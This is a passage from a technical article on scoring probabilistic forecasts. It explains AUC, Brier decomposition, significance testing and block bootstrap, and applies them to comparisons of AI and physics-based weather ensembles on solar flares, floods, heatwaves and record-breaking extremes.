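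Dimitriadis and colleagues apply the method to one-day-ahead forecasts of solar flares for 577 days in 2016 and 2017. Flares of at least the chosen size occurred on 30% of those days.

| Forecast | AUC | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOAA | 0.839 | 0.144 | 0.006 | 0.073 |
| SIDC (Belgium) | 0.781 | 0.172 | 0.014 | 0.053 |
| ASSA (South Korea) | 0.730 | 0.184 | 0.007 | 0.035 |
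| MCSTAT (Ireland) | 0.782 | 0.193 | 0.034 | 0.052 |

NOAA is best on every measure. MCSTAT has a larger AUC than ASSA, but its Brier score is worse because its probabilities are less well calibrated. Recalibration would lower the Brier score to about 0.159 for MCSTAT but only to 0.176 for ASSA, at least on these days, so MCSTAT is the better starting point for a developer who can recalibrate. For someone who has to use the published probabilities, the choice depends on the cost-loss ratio. MCSTAT has the lower Murphy curve up to about 0.30, and ASSA does above 0.50.

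Spaeth and Roberts (2026) show in *Ensemble size effects on conditional reliability estimates* that a small ensemble can look unreliable on a reliability diagram even if its members come from exactly the right distribution.

### When the curves cross

ROC curves are much more informative when the forecasts are calibrated. Dimitriadis and colleagues prove that the ROC curves of two calibrated forecasts cross as many times as their Murphy curves do. So if one calibrated forecast has a higher ROC curve than another throughout, it is at least as good for every user. If the curves cross, the forecast with the larger area may be worse for some users.

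Their illustration starts from a true chance of the event that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Forecast A states the true chance if it is below 25% or above 75%, and otherwise says 50%. Forecast B states the true chance if it is between 25% and 75%, but says 12.5% for anything lower and 87.5% for anything higher. Both are calibrated. Working out the scores, with value measured as a share of the value of a perfect forecast, gives:

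| | Forecast A | Forecast B |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Brier score | 0.177 | 0.169 |
| Value to a user with α = 0.1 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Value to a user with α = 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.50 |

B has the larger area and the better Brier score, but it is useless to someone with a cost-loss ratio of 0.1. Its probabilities are never below 12.5%, so this user acts every day, as they would without a forecast, whereas they can use A to identify the safe days.

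The statistician David Hand objects more generally to how the AUC weights users. For calibrated forecasts, one can write the AUC as an average over users with different cost-loss ratios, but each user's weight depends on the probabilities the system issues. Hand called this dependence absurd. If two systems issued forecasts for the same town, the AUC would weight the residents differently for each system, even though the residents and their costs are the same.

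Dimitriadis and colleagues suggest using the discrimination part of the Brier score instead, which weights all cost-loss ratios equally. The weights are then the same for every system, but they may not be realistic. The published estimates of α listed earlier run from 0.01 to 0.125, so equal weighting gives almost nine tenths of the weight to ratios outside that range. If the likely users are known, it is better to compare the systems at those users' ratios. The AUC is the natural choice when the task is to pick the riskier of two cases.

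### How much of the gap is luck

A different 100 days would have given the five-member ensemble a different AUC. The Mann-Whitney test compares the observed AUC with what guessing would produce. Under guessing, the AUC would have a standard deviation of 0.067, after correcting for ties. The observed 0.910 is about six standard deviations above 0.5, so guessing is not a plausible explanation. Beating guessing is a weak requirement, though, and the test doesn't show whether the ensemble is better than a rival.

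For that comparison, many researchers use a method that Elizabeth DeLong and colleagues published in 1988. It starts by giving each event day the share of non-event days it outranks, counting ties as half. In the example this share is 0.994 for an event day with five votes and 0.3125 for the one with none. Each non-event day similarly gets the share of event days that outrank it. If $s_1^2$ and $s_0^2$ are the variances of these two sets of shares, then

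$$\text{standard error of the AUC} = \sqrt{\frac{s_1^2}{n_1} + \frac{s_0^2}{n_0}}$$

where $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of event and non-event days. The result is 0.038, which puts the 95% interval at roughly 0.83 to 0.99. More than 60% of the variance comes from the single event day without a vote.

Two such intervals can overlap widely even when one system is reliably better, because a day that is hard for one system is often hard for the other. The comparison should therefore use the same days for both and look at the difference:

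$$z = \frac{\text{AUC}_A - \text{AUC}_B}{\sqrt{\text{Var}_A + \text{Var}_B - 2\,\text{Cov}_{AB}}}$$

If both areas have a standard error of 0.038 and are uncorrelated, the standard error of the difference is 0.054. With a correlation of 0.9, it is 0.017, which is small enough to make a difference of 0.04 significant at the 5% level.

Both tests, in their standard form, treat the days as independent, which they rarely are. A heatwave can last a week and cover hundreds of grid points, with each day at each point counted as a separate success or failure. If the 20 event days in the example belonged to only five storms, and the votes hardly differed within a storm, the standard error would nearly double to about 0.07. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) had just 28 cases of heat at their most extreme threshold, and they warn that neighbouring cases may belong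 to the same weather event.

A block bootstrap allows for this dependence:

1. Divide the record into blocks of consecutive dates, keeping all grid points for a date together.
2. Draw blocks at random, with replacement, until the new record is as long as the original.
3. Compute both systems' AUCs from the new record and subtract one from the other.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

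Wessel and colleagues bootstrapped their own scores using five-day blocks and 2,000 repetitions, with 90% intervals. Blocks of one and ten days led to the same conclusions. For the AUC, the whole area has to be recalculated in each repetition, because it compares days with one another and is not an average of daily scores. If the record covers only one summer, the bootstrap still tests the forecasts only on that summer's weather, however many repetitions are used.

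### One run against fifty

An ensemble can have a larger AUC than a single yes-or-no forecast just because its ROC curve has more points. This is why the five-member ensemble had a larger AUC than its own majority decision.

Other scores can favour the single decision. Among 17 forecasts of stronger solar flares that Dimitriadis and colleagues examined, the best Brier score by far belonged to NICT, a Japanese forecast that states only 0% or 100%. It had the lowest Murphy curve at most cost-loss ratios. The logarithmic score, which punishes a confident error without limit, gave it the worst possible result. (The test had only about 15 flares, so the ranking is uncertain in any case.)

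Single runs also differ in what they represent. A physics-based run such as ECMWF's HRES follows one possible course of the weather, whereas an AI model trained to minimize squared error learns to predict the average of the possible outcomes, which is smoother. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues found that ECMWF's ensemble mean was likewise too smooth to be a plausible state of the atmosphere, although it had the lowest squared error of the forecasts they compared. An average seldom reaches an extreme event threshold, so an AI run that predicts 38 °C before most 40 °C days gets few hits at a threshold of 40 °C. Varying the warning level, as Pic and colleagues do, would show how well those forecasts still distinguish 40 °C days from other days.

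A fair comparison therefore uses the single run's full range of predicted values, and either uses ensembles with the same number of members or allows for the difference. It also starts the systems and checks their forecasts without favouring any of them.

### Floods in Pakistan and heat in China

These problems combine in the ensembles that Almeida and colleagues built from AI weather models. An earlier version of their study reports ROC skill scores for August 2022, with the event threshold at the local 99th percentile. For heavy rain in Pakistan one day ahead, GraphCast scored 0.83 (an AUC of 0.915) with starting conditions altered along the directions in which errors grow fastest, and 0.76 (an AUC of 0.88) with random noise. FuXi's score fell from 0.77 to 0.19 as the lead time increased. For the heatwave in China one day ahead, SFNO scored 0.93, the best of the models with altered starting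 conditions. ECMWF's AIFS ENS, trained as an ensemble from the start, scored 0.95.

AIFS ENS scored significantly higher than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble up to five days ahead for the rain and seven for the heat. The significance test allows for dependence between places and dates, but it is described as using the difference in ROC skill at each grid point on each date. One grid point on one date has a single outcome, from which an AUC can't be calculated, so the significance levels are hard to interpret.

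Much of southern China was also above its 99th percentile on most days that month, so the event was not rare in the test. As with other pooled scores, some of the score may come from identifying where the heat was.

The revised version compares the systems worldwide at thresholds from the 90th to the 99.5th percentile. It also varies the ensemble size from 2 to 50 members for five-day forecasts at the 99th percentile. AIFS ENS had the best ROC skill for the amount of computing it used, at every size and for all six weather variables. With 30 members and only simple noise, FuXi and GraphCast came close to it for temperature. The choice of model mattered more than the method of altering the starting conditions.

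The effect of adding members is harder to judge because small ensembles lose more of the ROC curve. In the two-normal model used earlier, with a base rate of 1%, this loss alone would lower the ROC skill score from 0.69 with 50 members to 0.41 with 10. The loss is also larger for rarer events, so a drop in the score towards the 99.5th percentile would not by itself mean that the models discriminate less well there.

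Which system is preferable can also depend on how much computing each one needs. Finding the fastest-growing errors takes three extra model runs for each member, so 50 such members need as much computing as 200 with simple noise. A weather service with little computing power could reasonably choose simple noise even if it gives a slightly smaller area.

### Record-breaking weather

Recent studies of record-breaking weather seem to contradict each other. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared HRES with single runs of GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi. It defined a record as a value beyond any seen at the same grid point in the same calendar month from 1979 to 2017. For heat, cold and wind records set in 2020, HRES had smaller errors than the AI models at almost every lead time. The AI models predicted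 too few records, and their forecasts fell further short when records were broken by larger margins.

Judging forecasts only on days when a record occurred leaves out false alarms, so it rewards a model that predicts records too often. Zhang and colleagues recognised this and also tested the cases in which the forecast exceeded the record. HRES again did better, but this second test leaves out misses.

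Zhang and colleagues also drew precision-recall curves, and HRES's were consistently higher than GraphCast's. Davis and Goadrich's theorem would imply the same for the ROC curves if both models had been checked against the same outcomes. But HRES was checked against ECMWF's operational analysis and GraphCast against ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather. The two data sets contain different records, so the theorem does not apply.

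*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested single runs against the same data for 2022. The table shows its results for heat records, with an AUC calculated from each model's one ROC point, assuming that records make up 1% of cases.

| Model | Records caught | False alarms per record | One-point AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 53% | 0.99 | 0.76 |
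| GraphCast | 30% | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Aurora | 27% | 0.11 | 0.63 |
| Pangu-Weather | 18% | 0.18 | 0.59 |

HRES has by far the largest area, but it also predicted heat records 1.5 times as often as they occurred, while Aurora, an AI model from Microsoft, predicted them 0.38 times as often. There are so many non-events that the extra false alarms barely move the ROC point to the right. Biegert and colleagues separated calibration from discrimination and found that most of the difference between the models came from calibration. Discrimination was broadly similar, with Pangu-Weather the weakest. A model can therefore get a larger one-point AUC by predicting records more often, without being better at distinguishing records from non-events.

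*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) recalibrated every model in the same way before comparing them. GraphCast and FuXi gave the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings. Van Velthoven and colleagues caution that this kind of method fits the correction to the test data, so users may not see the same gains on future data.

Wessel and colleagues compared ensembles instead of single runs and reached the opposite conclusion to Zhang and colleagues. They tested two of Google's AI ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, against ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on land temperatures in 2022. For record heat three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score was 24% better than the ECMWF ensemble's, and WeatherGen's was 21% better. The AI ensembles also did better on a version of the continuous ranked probability score that counts only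 the extreme part of the distribution.

Wessel and colleagues did not report an AUC, and their scores depend on calibration as well as discrimination. Correcting the physics-based ensemble improved its Brier score by 14%, which suggests that calibration explains much of the gap between it and WeatherNext 2. WeatherNext 2 still scored about 12% better than the corrected ensemble, which suggests that it also discriminates better. However, the corrected ensemble predicted records too often, and another correction method might have done better.

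Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of the observed heat records were higher than every member of the 50-member physics-based ensemble. For the 64-member WeatherNext 2, the share was 9–17%. The 39–45% is an upper limit on the share of records for which no member predicted a record. For example, if the old record was 38 °C, the highest member predicted 39 °C and the temperature reached 40 °C, the observation was above every member, but at least one had predicted a record. If no member had predicted a record for any of the 39–45%, the trapezoidal AUC could not exceed about 0.78 to 0.81. If members had predicted records for some of them, this maximum would be higher.

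Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles, including WeatherNext 2, on a coarser grid. All four beat the physics-based ensemble on heat and cold records when scored against ERA5. On wind records, three did better and a small version of GenCast did worse. For heat two days ahead, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's gain came from giving records a lower probability in cases where none occurred. That is a real improvement, but it does not show that the model gives better warning of the records that do occur.

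The choice of reference data can reverse these rankings. Wessel and colleagues counted 795,818 record cases in ECMWF's operational analysis and 622,799 in ERA5, but only 317,268 appeared in both. The AI ensembles' clear lead came from tests against the operational analysis, which developers had also used to train them. Against ERA5, the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score for heat records three days ahead, but not at three and a half. Wessel and colleagues also tested the forecasts against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, which neither AI model was trained on directly. The AI ensembles led by 7–10% at three days and 16–19% at three and a half.
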